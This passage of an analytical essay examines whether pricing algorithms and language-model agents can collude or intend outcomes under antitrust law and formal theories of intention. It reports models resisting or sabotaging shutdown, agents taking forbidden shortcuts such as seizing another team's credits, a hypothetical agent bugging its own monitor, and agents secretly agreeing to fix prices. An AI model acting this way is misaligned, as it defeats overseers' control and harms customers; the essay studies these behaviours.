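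Communication is easier to prove, because emails and witnesses can reveal it. The communication need not be an explicit offer and reply. Harrington thinks an expression of intent is enough if firms then rely on one another to restrict competition. *Conscious Parallelism* (Bunda, 2006) cites antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp's view that courts have stayed close to requiring an ordinary common-law agreement.

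The distinction has critics. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow finds it ironic that the law heavily punishes firms for talk that helps them collude but allows the collusion if they manage it without talking. In a 2002 case, Posner's court suggested that a firm that raises its price expecting rivals to follow could be making an offer, which the rivals accept by raising theirs. On that view, much tacit collusion would count as agreement.

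The critics are right that consumers suffer equally whether or not firms have an agreement. But the present rule rests largely on what can be proved in court, and courts cannot observe what managers think. That reason is weaker for a program that an auditor can test, which is why Harrington proposes banning certain pricing rules outright.

### Harrington's argument that self-taught programs make no agreement

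Under the law as it stands, Harrington argues that the owners of the two programs have done nothing unlawful. The argument runs as follows:

1. American law prohibits agreeing to collude rather than collusion itself, and courts look for an overt act of communication.
2. The programs use only information that a competitive market would also provide, such as past prices and sales. They post no extra messages, so there is no such act.
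3. The managers have no mutual understanding. Each adopted a program independently, without foreseeing the high prices.
4. A company answers for its employees, even when they disobey instructions. It might also answer for its software, but then the software itself would need a meeting of minds.
5. If Searle is right, a program understands nothing.
6. Even if it did, each program would also have to understand that the other was keeping its price high on the same understanding. Harrington doubts that a court would accept this.

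The opening premise is a fair account of American practice but needs adjusting for Europe, where one firm's disclosure and another's silence can be enough to establish a concerted practice.

An auditor should check the assumption that the programs have no channel for sending each other messages. In the early 1990s, the US Justice Department accused eight airlines of negotiating through their shared fare database. According to the department, the airlines posted future fares with start and end dates, then changed or withdrew them depending on how rivals responded. The airlines settled. A program that can post prices before customers can pay them might learn to use those prices in the same way. Harrington accepts that coordinating through arbitrary messages would be unlawful, but treats coordination through genuine prices as lawful.

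It is harder now than when Harrington wrote to assume that managers do not foresee collusion, because an owner can easily read about pricing programs that learned to collude. The conclusion still holds, though, because the owners' defence depends on their not communicating rather than on their ignorance. Posner held that a firm may lawfully raise its price while counting on competitors to do the same, provided they do not communicate about it. Two owners who each expect their programs to settle on high prices, and never contact each other, are in much the same position.

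Some lawyers object that software is always a product of its programmers, who could have programmed it to obey the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that for human managers, obeying the Act means not communicating with competitors about prices, and these programs already meet that standard. This is a good answer to a charge under existing law, but it also shows that existing law demands little of programmers.

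The appeal to Searle is the weakest step in Harrington's argument. Companies do not understand anything in Searle's sense either, yet courts regularly find that they have agreed, though companies agree through people who do understand. A court that adopted a functional criterion could disregard Searle. But Harrington's conclusion about Q-learners does not depend on Searle. Shop A's table contains eight profit estimates, none of which represents what shop B's program expects or why that program sets the prices it does, so there is no mutual understanding even on an undemanding functional test.

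For other kinds of program, the last step is mainly a prediction about how judges will rule. Agents that can write out what they think a rival expects make that prediction less reliable.

### When the agents write to each other

Suppose both shops switch to language-model agents that can send messages. Shop A's agent offers to keep its price high for as long as shop B's does, and B's agent writes back to accept. Neither owner asked for this or knows about it.

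Harrington's argument no longer works, because the agents have communicated overtly. One side sought assent and the other communicated it, as the *Monsanto* footnote requires. If the owners had written the same messages, they could hardly deny that they had an agreement. The agents' sincerity may not matter much, since a firm that joins a cartel and then secretly undercuts it has still joined.

The remaining question is whether the agents' conduct can be attributed to their owner. The American rule that holds companies responsible for disobedient employees was made for people, and a court would have to extend it to software. A criminal conviction would be harder still. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that criminal antitrust offences require intent, for which knowledge of the probable effects can be enough, and an owner who knew nothing of the messages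 had neither the intent nor that knowledge.

In Europe, the nearest precedent may be *VM Remonts* (2016), in which an outside contractor had prepared competing bids for a Latvian school-catering tender. The European Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for such a contractor's conduct in three situations: it directed or controlled the contractor, it knew of the anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute, or it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. If a court treated software like a contractor, a shop that gives its pricing agent an open channel to a competitor's agent could fall under the third situation. It might also fall under the first, since the owner writes the agent's instructions.

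In *Eturas*, a travel agency could defend itself by proving that nobody had opened the message. That defence is harder to apply when a shop's logs show that its agent received a message no employee saw. If only a person's awareness counts, firms can avoid liability by leaving correspondence to software. Treating the agent's awareness as the firm's would give the owner the same incentive to supervise an agent as to supervise a sales manager.

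The presumption from *T-Mobile* suits these agents unusually well because their owners can test it. Nobody could test what the Dutch networks would have paid their dealers in the autumn of 2001 without the June meeting, but a shop that has kept its agent's instructions and notes can run the agent again with the message removed. If its prices stay the same over many runs, the owner has some evidence against the presumption. If they fall, the authority has evidence that the message raised prices, of a kind it could rarely get from people.

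### How contract law judges assent

Contract law already lets programs bind people who do not know what the programs are doing, because it judges assent by outward signs. Under this approach, called the objective theory of assent, a farmer who said he had been joking was still held to his contract.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, but only if the law attributes the electronic agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

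UNCITRAL's Model Law of 2024 supplies a rule of attribution, but it also prevents a party from relying on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If shop A's purchasing agent orders ten thousand copies of one novel by mistake, a supplier who can see the mistake may not be able to insist on the sale. The test depends on what each side could have expected, so nobody has to establish what the agent intended.

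The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) depended on what a party to the contracts knew. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left few orders on the market. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set for when market data ran short. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known of the mistake.

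No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew and believed between writing the program and the time of the trades. He had not expected anyone to trade at the fallback price by mistake, so the defence failed. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He considered the error obvious.

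The majority's approach suits a program that does only what its programmer wrote. The trial judge stressed this point and left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". In the two-shop case, the programmer wrote a learning rule and never chose the high price, so a court looking for the programmer's knowledge of a price-fixing scheme would find none. Mance's question could still be answered, because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the trade when writing the program.

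Borrowing the objective theory from contract law would help competition law with evidence, since messages between agents are outward signs of assent. But contract law enforces those signs largely to protect the other party, who may have relied on them. In a price-fixing case, the other party is the accomplice, and the customers who pay too much never saw the messages. A court could reasonably hold an owner to a purchase that an agent made without permission, yet require more than outward signs of assent before punishing the same owner for conspiracy. It might require less to order an end to the conduct than to punish the owner.

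### Shared software and human choices

When competitors use pricing software, courts have so far looked for an agreement in what people decided to do with it. In 2015, David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace. He had agreed on prices with competitors, then wrote code that made his company's pricing software follow the agreement. Because the people had already agreed, prosecutors did not need a theory of what the program intended.

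That earlier step was missing in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Hotel guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed pricing software from Cendyn. The trial court dismissed the case in 2024 because the hotels had signed up at different times, did not have to follow the software's recommendations and, by the guests' own account, had not pooled confidential data through it. On appeal, the guests dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued instead that the licences themselves restrained trade. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2025, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each buying the same pricing advice.

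This matches a 2017 US Justice Department statement, quoted by Harrington, that competitors who independently adopt the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable, even if it makes their prices more interdependent. In *Eturas*, by contrast, the administrator told the agencies about a common cap, and those that knew about it could choose whether to object.

None of these cases required a court to find an agreement between the programs themselves. To make that finding about a pair of agents, a court or regulator would need evidence of:

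- contact: the agents exchange information about future prices, directly or through a platform, and not just through the prices that customers pay. Two Q-learners that see only each other's past prices fail here;
- awareness: the information reaches each agent in a form it can use, such as text in a language model's context;
- acceptance: one agent seeks the other's assent and receives it, in words or through a course of dealing. In EU law, silence may be enough from a party that knows of the plan;
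- an effect on conduct: each agent prices differently because of the contact. EU courts presume this unless the firm proves otherwise;
- mutual dependence: each agent keeps its price high on the understanding that the other will do the same, which is what makes the scheme a common one;
- attribution: a legal rule treats the agents' exchange as the conduct of the firms that use them.

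## Intention as the reason an agent acts

If shop A's program keeps its price high on the understanding that shop B's program will do the same, B's high price must be one of the reasons A's program keeps its price high. Ashton's test of whether a program aims at a result relies on a similar idea. Computer scientists have defined this idea precisely enough to use in calculations and have tried it on real systems.

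### Testing sets of outcomes

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a causal model, a list of variables with equations showing how some depend on others. For the two shops, the variables might be A's price, B's later price and A's profit. If B follows the harsh scheme, one equation makes B's later price high when A keeps its price high and low when A undercuts. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. To guarantee B's high price, an analyst would replace B's equation with one that sets the price high whatever A does.

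The agent's beliefs are probabilities for the causal models that might be true, and its utility is a number for how good each outcome would be. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

This rough version fails for people who have more than one sufficient reason to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. He wants them both dead, and either death would be reason enough. If one of them were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Applying the rough version to each death separately therefore gives the wrong result that he intends neither.

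Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of outcomes. An agent intends to affect a set if some other action would be at least as good were everything in the set going to happen anyway, and if no smaller set has this property. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths were certain, but he would still have a reason if only one were, so he intends both. The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, the certainty of Rufus's death would be enough to remove his reason, so Sibella's death would not belong to the set.

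So far, the definition identifies what an agent is trying to affect, but not in which direction. For a surgeon who attempts a desperate operation, it shows only that the surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends only the best of the results it thinks possible.

### Ward and colleagues' repair

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this addition goes wrong when luck can produce the best result. Suppose a video app earns more the longer its user watches. It can hold her attention with videos she likes or with addictive ones, but it earns the most when she happens to fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Because that is the best result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition counts it as the only one the app intends. By this definition, the app doesn't intend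 its addictive videos to keep her watching, even though it chose them for that purpose.

According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intended an outcome if an alternative action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been sure to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would rather not water them, so by watering them she intends to make them grow.

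The formal version uses causal influence models, which are causal models that mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities. A decision has no equation until the agent supplies a policy. Call the agent's policy π and the alternative π′. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y only if:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y held at the values it takes under π

The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it follows, π. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y were guaranteed. When the right side is at least as large, the outcomes in Y are enough to explain why the agent preferred π.

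Y must also be minimal, as it was for Louis, and Ward and colleagues extend this condition to the circumstances in which an outcome is held fixed. Their model covers every way that chance could turn out, and the analyst holds an outcome fixed only in the cases where this is needed for the inequality to hold. On nights when the user falls asleep regardless, holding her viewing fixed changes nothing, so those nights are excluded. The app therefore intends her viewing only on nights when its choice of video affects whether she watches. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision caused that outcome according to its own model of the world, so an agent cannot intend something it believes it cannot influence.

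The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to find beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If one of these steps were sure to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so under this definition it intends every step.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the model contains a causal path from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. An auditor can therefore start with a quick check for such a path. If B's price has no effect on A's profit, A's program cannot be pricing high to influence B's price. Finding a path shows only that the intention is possible.

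### The strategist and the creature of habit

The definition applies to a single decision, so let A choose once between always pricing high and always pricing low, and treat everything B does after the first round as one variable. With the harsh scheme and a discount factor of 0.9, A's two courses are worth:

| | B reacts to A's price | B's price stays high regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays high** | 100 | 100 |
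| **A undercuts** | 68 | 140 |

If B's price were sure to stay high, undercutting would be worth more than pricing high, so the inequality holds. If nothing is held fixed, undercutting is worth only 68 and the inequality fails, so no smaller set satisfies it. A strategist (a seller that chooses its price by comparing these values) therefore prices high in order to keep B's price high.

If B never punishes a price cut, undercutting is worth 140 without any guarantee. A seller that still prices high chooses poorly, but it doesn't intend B's high price, because its own price has no effect on B's.

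A seller that prices high from habit, against a rival that does punish, is a harder case. Its payoffs are the ones in the table, so the inequality holds for this seller too if the analyst assumes that it wants profit and has correct beliefs about B. The inequality can hold even if the seller never compared the two courses of action. The analyst could reply that a seller acting from habit has no desire for profit, but would then need a way to find out what a seller wants.

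Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which doesn't require knowing the agent's desires or beliefs. An auditor guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Once B's price is sure to stay high, the strategist undercuts it, while the habitual seller keeps pricing high and so fails the test.

The two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and departs from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better. The two shops illustrate the proof. Staying high is worth 100 with or without the guarantee, because B's price was going to be high anyway. If a perfect optimiser switches to undercutting under the guarantee, undercutting must be worth at least 100, which is what the inequality requires. Conversely, if the guarantee makes undercutting worth more than 100, a perfect optimiser has to switch. The condition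 about strict improvement deals with ties.

The two versions give different results for the habitual seller because it does not optimise. Most real programs optimise imperfectly, and the behavioural version is easier to apply to them because an auditor can observe prices but has to guess at desires. However, the behavioural version counts any change of policy, sensible or not, so a program that switched to random prices whenever its market data changed would pass. An auditor should therefore also check that the program takes advantage of the guarantee, in this case by undercutting.

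### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on two systems that are now old. One was a reinforcement learner that played CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Earlier researchers had placed the coin directly in front of the trained agent and found that it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Since putting the coin within easy reach did not change the agent's policy, getting the coin had not been its reason for running right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. In the original levels, an observer could have thought that both agents were trying to get the coin.

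The first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. The coin could still have been one of several reasons, as each of Louis's victims was. Ruling that out would require testing every relevant set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues concede is infeasible in practice.

The other system was OpenAI's GPT-4. Ward and colleagues guaranteed outcomes by changing what the user wrote. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it gave its first answer to get the user to seek help.

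In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user had already said "banana" but continued if the user had said "apple", which shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to any mention of fruit.

The test gave a wrong result in a case that had no such control. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

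Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Or it may have known all along, and the mention made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. They accept that in the latter case GPT-4 may have instructed the user intentionally. But on either explanation, GPT-4 refused because the user mentioned C-4, not because the user already knew how to make it. An experimenter could check by having the user say that they did *not* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 still refused, the literal reading would lose its support.

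An auditor could take the same precaution with a language-model agent that sets shop A's prices. In half of the runs, the agent's context would include a note that B has printed its high prices in a catalogue and cannot change them for a year. In the other half, the note would mention the catalogue but say that B can change its prices at any time. If the agent undercuts B much more often after the first note, it was probably pricing high because of how B would react.

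### Tests on newer models

Experiments on newer models have made similar comparisons, though without using Ward and colleagues' definition. The most disputed of these experiments concern shutdown. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown that would have interrupted them partway through a series of maths problems. This could look like an intention to survive.

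Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a follow-up with a similar set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight ahead in only 7% of 1,000 runs with the step that would shut it down. In the others, it tried things such as submitting its answers early or reading the shutdown script. When the researchers moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, Gemini complied in every run, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models' compliance once the task was finished suggests that they had resisted in order to finish it.

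The researchers also told the models that the shutdown took priority over everything else. All three complied every time, even after reading that a newer model would replace them. Their compliance is weaker evidence about their original reasons, because the statement gave them a new instruction to follow and did not guarantee any outcome.

A commenter objected that the models had still recognised that staying on would help them, and that a clear instruction had merely outweighed this. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task is no evidence of a general drive to survive. They can both be right, because by Ward and colleagues' definition the models intended to stay on, just as the coffee robot does, but as a means. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish means from ends by breaking the link between the two and checking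 whether the agent still responds to the supposed means. Moving the shutdown came close to breaking that link, and once staying on no longer helped with the task, the models stopped trying to stay on.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a larger set of comparisons on ten models, using seven computing tasks that each had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could do so by taking credits from another team. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in under 1% if it did not. Blocking the official procedure raised the use of a forbidden shortcut from 4 of 210 runs to 37. Telling agents that the task was critical had no effect.

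This is good evidence that agents took the shortcuts because of what the shortcuts achieved. But two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that their benchmark records the models' behaviour, not their underlying goals.

Rates like these describe a tendency, but a court usually has to judge a single episode. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes a method for doing so. An analyst scores the episode for how much agency the program had and how intentional its behaviour looks. If the agency score is too low, or the intention score falls between two thresholds, the analyst reports that the evidence is insufficient, then generates similar scenarios and averages the scores across them. The option of reporting insufficient evidence would help a court, since the basic causal test gives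 only a yes or a no.

Testing more scenarios will not always help. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can make reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, and so work out from its behaviour what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so several combinations may fit the same behaviour, as in the translation case. The right remedy can depend on which combination is correct. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. The developer needs a very different fix if the agent is scheming than if it is confused.

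### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

The alternatives an analyst considers can also change which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

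For shop A, the obvious alternative to a high price is undercutting. But an analyst could instead compare the high price only with taking the book off sale, which earns A nothing. Even with B's price held high, withdrawing the book is not as good for A as earning 100, so by this comparison A does not intend B's high price. A defendant's expert witness would have good reason to prefer this comparison. A regulator could rule it out by specifying in advance that the alternative is the competitive price.

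The choice of variables matters in much the same way. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person also intends his death. Similarly, if a model has separate variables for B's high price and the harm to B's customers, A's program intends only the high price. If a single variable covers both, the program also intends the harm.

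With separate variables, the harm to B's customers is a side effect. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes side effects, as direct intent does in criminal law. A court that also recognises oblique intent would therefore need separate evidence of what the agent foresaw.

### The policy or the process that made it

A guarantee can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent has a chance to adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that come before an agent settles on its policy from changes that come after. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will run right. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the mouse will run left once it has had time to learn this.

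By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would still turn the heater on in the cold if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly hold that, for most reinforcement learners, the trained policy counts as an agent only together with its training process.

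For shop A's frozen Q-learner, the verdict again depends on whether "the program" includes its training. Kenton and colleagues recommend including the process that created a system when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. This makes sense for a regulator who wants to predict what a retrained program will do, but it is less helpful for deciding whom to blame, since training can favour high prices without anyone having foreseen them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead assesses intent at the level of design, counting an outcome as intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. By that standard, the developers of a general-purpose learning rule would not intend high prices unless they had chosen the rule because it produced them.

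A language-model agent can adapt to a guarantee as soon as it reads about it, which makes the test much easier to run but also easier to pass. Ward and colleagues assume that GPT-4 has changed its policy whenever its replies differ in meaning, even though the network has not changed. By the same standard, a thermostat that switches off the heating when sunshine warms the room intends the room to be warm. This fits the undemanding sense in which Chalmers says a thermostat has a goal, but a court would require more before holding anyone liable.

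One response is to measure goal-directedness by degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces Kenton and colleagues' yes-or-no verdict with a score for how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that formal definitions like this one leave open what counts as wanting something. An overseer can use the score without settling that question, as long as the law specifies which goal to test for and what score is enough.

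An overseer also has to decide how many agents a system contains. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action and another, the actor, follows the critic's advice. The actor aims only to follow the advice and the critic only to predict accurately, but together they aim to influence the world to get more reward. A firm could split its pricing software the same way, with one module forecasting profits and another picking the price with the best forecast. An auditor who tested each module separately might find no intention to keep a rival's price high, so the test should cover the whole system.

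Kenton and colleagues' method can also make the opposite mistake. It merges agents that share the same utility, so it would count two programs whose rewards both came from the shops' combined profit as one agent, and an agreement requires at least two.

Ward and colleagues treat the choice of a policy as a single decision. This suits a Q-learner that has stopped learning, but a language-model agent decides again each time it sets a price, and its reason for pricing high on Monday may no longer be in its context on Tuesday.

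## Intention as commitment to a plan

Suppose shop A's owner wants shop B to keep its price high, and on Monday she keeps her own price high for that reason. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, she intends B's price to stay high. But the definition does not require Monday's intention to constrain what she does on Tuesday, when she may reconsider everything and start a sale.

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that intending to do something in the future requires more than having an aim. His planning theory, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises it, distinguishes a desire, which is a preference for some state of affairs, from an intention, which commits the agent to a course of action and limits what it deliberates about later.

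Suppose the owner decides to hold her price until the end of December. The decision gives her problems to solve, such as how to pay the rent if sales fall. It also rules out other plans. She may also want to run a half-price sale at Christmas, but she cannot sensibly intend both. The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice With Commitment*, make the same point about a cook with only one egg, who cannot intend both to boil it and to make an omelette with it. Finally, the owner does not readily reconsider her decision. If something gets in her way, she looks for another way to hold the price before giving up.

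One reason to resist reconsidering a plan is that it saves the agent from having to decide everything again at every moment, a point *Proactive AI* (2026) attributes to Bratman and his co-authors. This reason is weaker for a program that can write a new plan in seconds. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out mathematically what an ideal agent would do when part of its plan fails. It would patch the plan if the damage is shallow, write a new one if the damage is deep, and drop the goal if even a new plan would not be worthwhile. Changing a plan disrupts others who have arranged their own conduct around it. Tewari argues that as language models make planning easier, this disruption becomes the only reason to keep a plan.

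Shop A's program could lose a lot by abandoning its plan. If shop B keeps its price high because it expects A to do the same, A's program has a reason to stick to its plan, even if it could easily write another.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque describe how committed an agent is by specifying when it can drop a goal. An agent *x* has a "persistent goal" *p* if:

- it has the goal that *p* will become true: GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*);
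- it believes that *p* is not true yet: BEL(*x*, ¬*p*);
- before it drops the goal, it comes to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true: BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)).

(Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always".) Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of performing that action in the belief that it is about to do so. The belief condition excludes accidents. If the owner plans to cut her price on Friday and a typing error cuts it on Thursday, she has not carried out her intention.

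Let *p* be "both shops get through December without a price cut". If B cuts its price on 10 December, *p* can never be true, and A's owner may give up. A stubborn owner would keep trying anyway. An owner with no commitment might give up the day before because a customer complained, even though *p* was still possible.

These conditions are too strict for some cases. If A's owner decides on the fifth to stop selling books, *p* is still possible but no longer matters to her. Cohen and Levesque therefore also let an agent drop a goal once it believes that some further condition *q*, on which the goal depends, is false. Here *q* is "A sells books".

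An auditor then has to find out what *q* is. If it is "holding the price is still the most profitable option", the agent may drop its goal whenever its profit forecast changes, so its commitment is very weak.

### Habit in reinforcement learners

Shop A's frozen Q-learner resists reconsideration, because its table cannot change, but it has little else that Bratman's theory requires. It does not look for means, since the table already gives a preferred price for every situation, and it has no other plans for that price to rule out. It also cannot abandon a goal it learns is impossible, because it has no beliefs about what is possible.

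*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that an agent can act intentionally without planning. The title refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is quick and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. A trained Q-learner recognises a situation and looks up what to do, much as a commuter turns left at the usual junction without thinking. Philosophers have argued that habitual actions like the commuter's are intentional.

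The law offers some support for the view that acting without reflection does not show a lack of intent. A defendant who did something while asleep can plead automatism and may escape liability altogether, but one who briefly lost control after provocation gets at most a reduction, typically from murder to a lesser offence.

The analogy has a gap, though. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, whose work the argument relies on, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the agent consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. The commuter once decided to take that route to work, whereas the Q-learner acquired its habit from thousands of rewards without ever making a decision.

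Even if consciousness is not required, something must have selected the outcome before the habit formed. For the Q-learner, only the training process could have done this. It is fair to call the table by itself "habit-like", as long as the term doesn't imply that the program once had a plan.

The lack of a plan also affects how an overseer can control the program. The overseer cannot tell a Q-learner not to aim at a high price for B, because it has no way to take in the instruction. *Model-Free RL Agents* discusses "shields", separate programs that block certain actions in certain situations. A shield often needs its own model of the world to determine which actions to block.

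### The intention quotient

An analyst can also set aside what happens inside a program and measure how far its policy promotes an outcome. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, call their measure the intention quotient:

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability of the outcome under the program's own policy. P_max is the probability under the policy that best promotes the outcome, and P_min under the policy that best avoids it. The difference between P_max and P_min is the program's "agency", or how much its choices can affect the outcome.

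Suppose B will price high next round with probability 0.9 if A prices high now, and 0.2 if A undercuts. A's agency over B's price is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If A's program prices high 80% of the time, B prices high with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The intention quotient is (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.8.

*Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, applies the method to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian near a crosswalk. A parked truck blocked the view and the road was wet. Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. Its intention quotient in the recorded accident was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. After 20 variations on the accident, such as a drier road or a clear view, the quotient was 0.84 and the agency 0.50, enough to meet the chosen thresholds for intentional behaviour.

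The malicious car scored 0.86, a reckless car that ignored pedestrians scored 0.53, and a cautious car scored 0.14. The method was still inconclusive about the reckless car after 100 scenarios. The scores match how the cars were designed, but testing three handmade cars in one scenario only demonstrates the method and does not validate it.

A high quotient shows that a policy promotes an outcome, but not that the program acts to bring it about. If B punishes price cuts, a seller that always charges high prices out of habit gets the maximum score of 1, and so does one that does so to keep B's price high. If some of B's customers cannot afford books whenever B's price is high, A's program also has the same quotient for that harmful side effect as for the high price.

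The thesis also uses the quotient to define commitment. A program is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's definition but uses the analyst's probabilities instead of the agent's beliefs, so a Q-learner could satisfy it. The definition allows a program to abandon a hopeless goal but doesn't require it to, so a program that keeps pursuing one also counts as committed.

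The definition also doesn't limit how late a commitment can begin. If a record ends with the outcome, the final step always satisfies the condition, because the outcome is certain by then. Every car that hits a pedestrian would therefore count as committed to doing so, even a cautious one that skidded. An analyst would have to report both whether there was a commitment and when it began.

### Are language-model agents stable enough?

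A language-model agent can do much of what the Q-learner cannot. Given a programming task, it can divide the task into parts, write a list of steps, and revise the list when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), discuss this as new evidence on whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think having these states requires internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that the models have such representations, but leave open whether they have the dispositions.

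Their doubts are about where an agent's goals come from and how long those goals last. A user sets the goal, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training produces tendencies that vary with the prompt. The objection that a user sets the goal is weak, since an employee who carries out an instruction still does so intentionally. The lack of memory matters less for agents that keep notes between sessions.

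Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, its actions are hard to explain as ways of pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies. Each session may create a separate agent with its own goals, so that an agent playing chess has the goal of winning and no goals about the poem another agent is writing. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs.

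The reply about separate agents works for a game of chess but causes trouble for long-term plans. If Monday's agent is not Friday's agent, Monday's agent cannot intend to hold the price on Friday and can only leave instructions for a successor. The appeal to a stable goal of pleasing the user predicts little unless someone specifies what the model would do to please a particular user, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please.

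Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models commit themselves to anything. A language model calculates a probability for each next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is chance rather than choice. A person can recognise a promise as her own, notice that she has broken it, and answer for doing so. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two.

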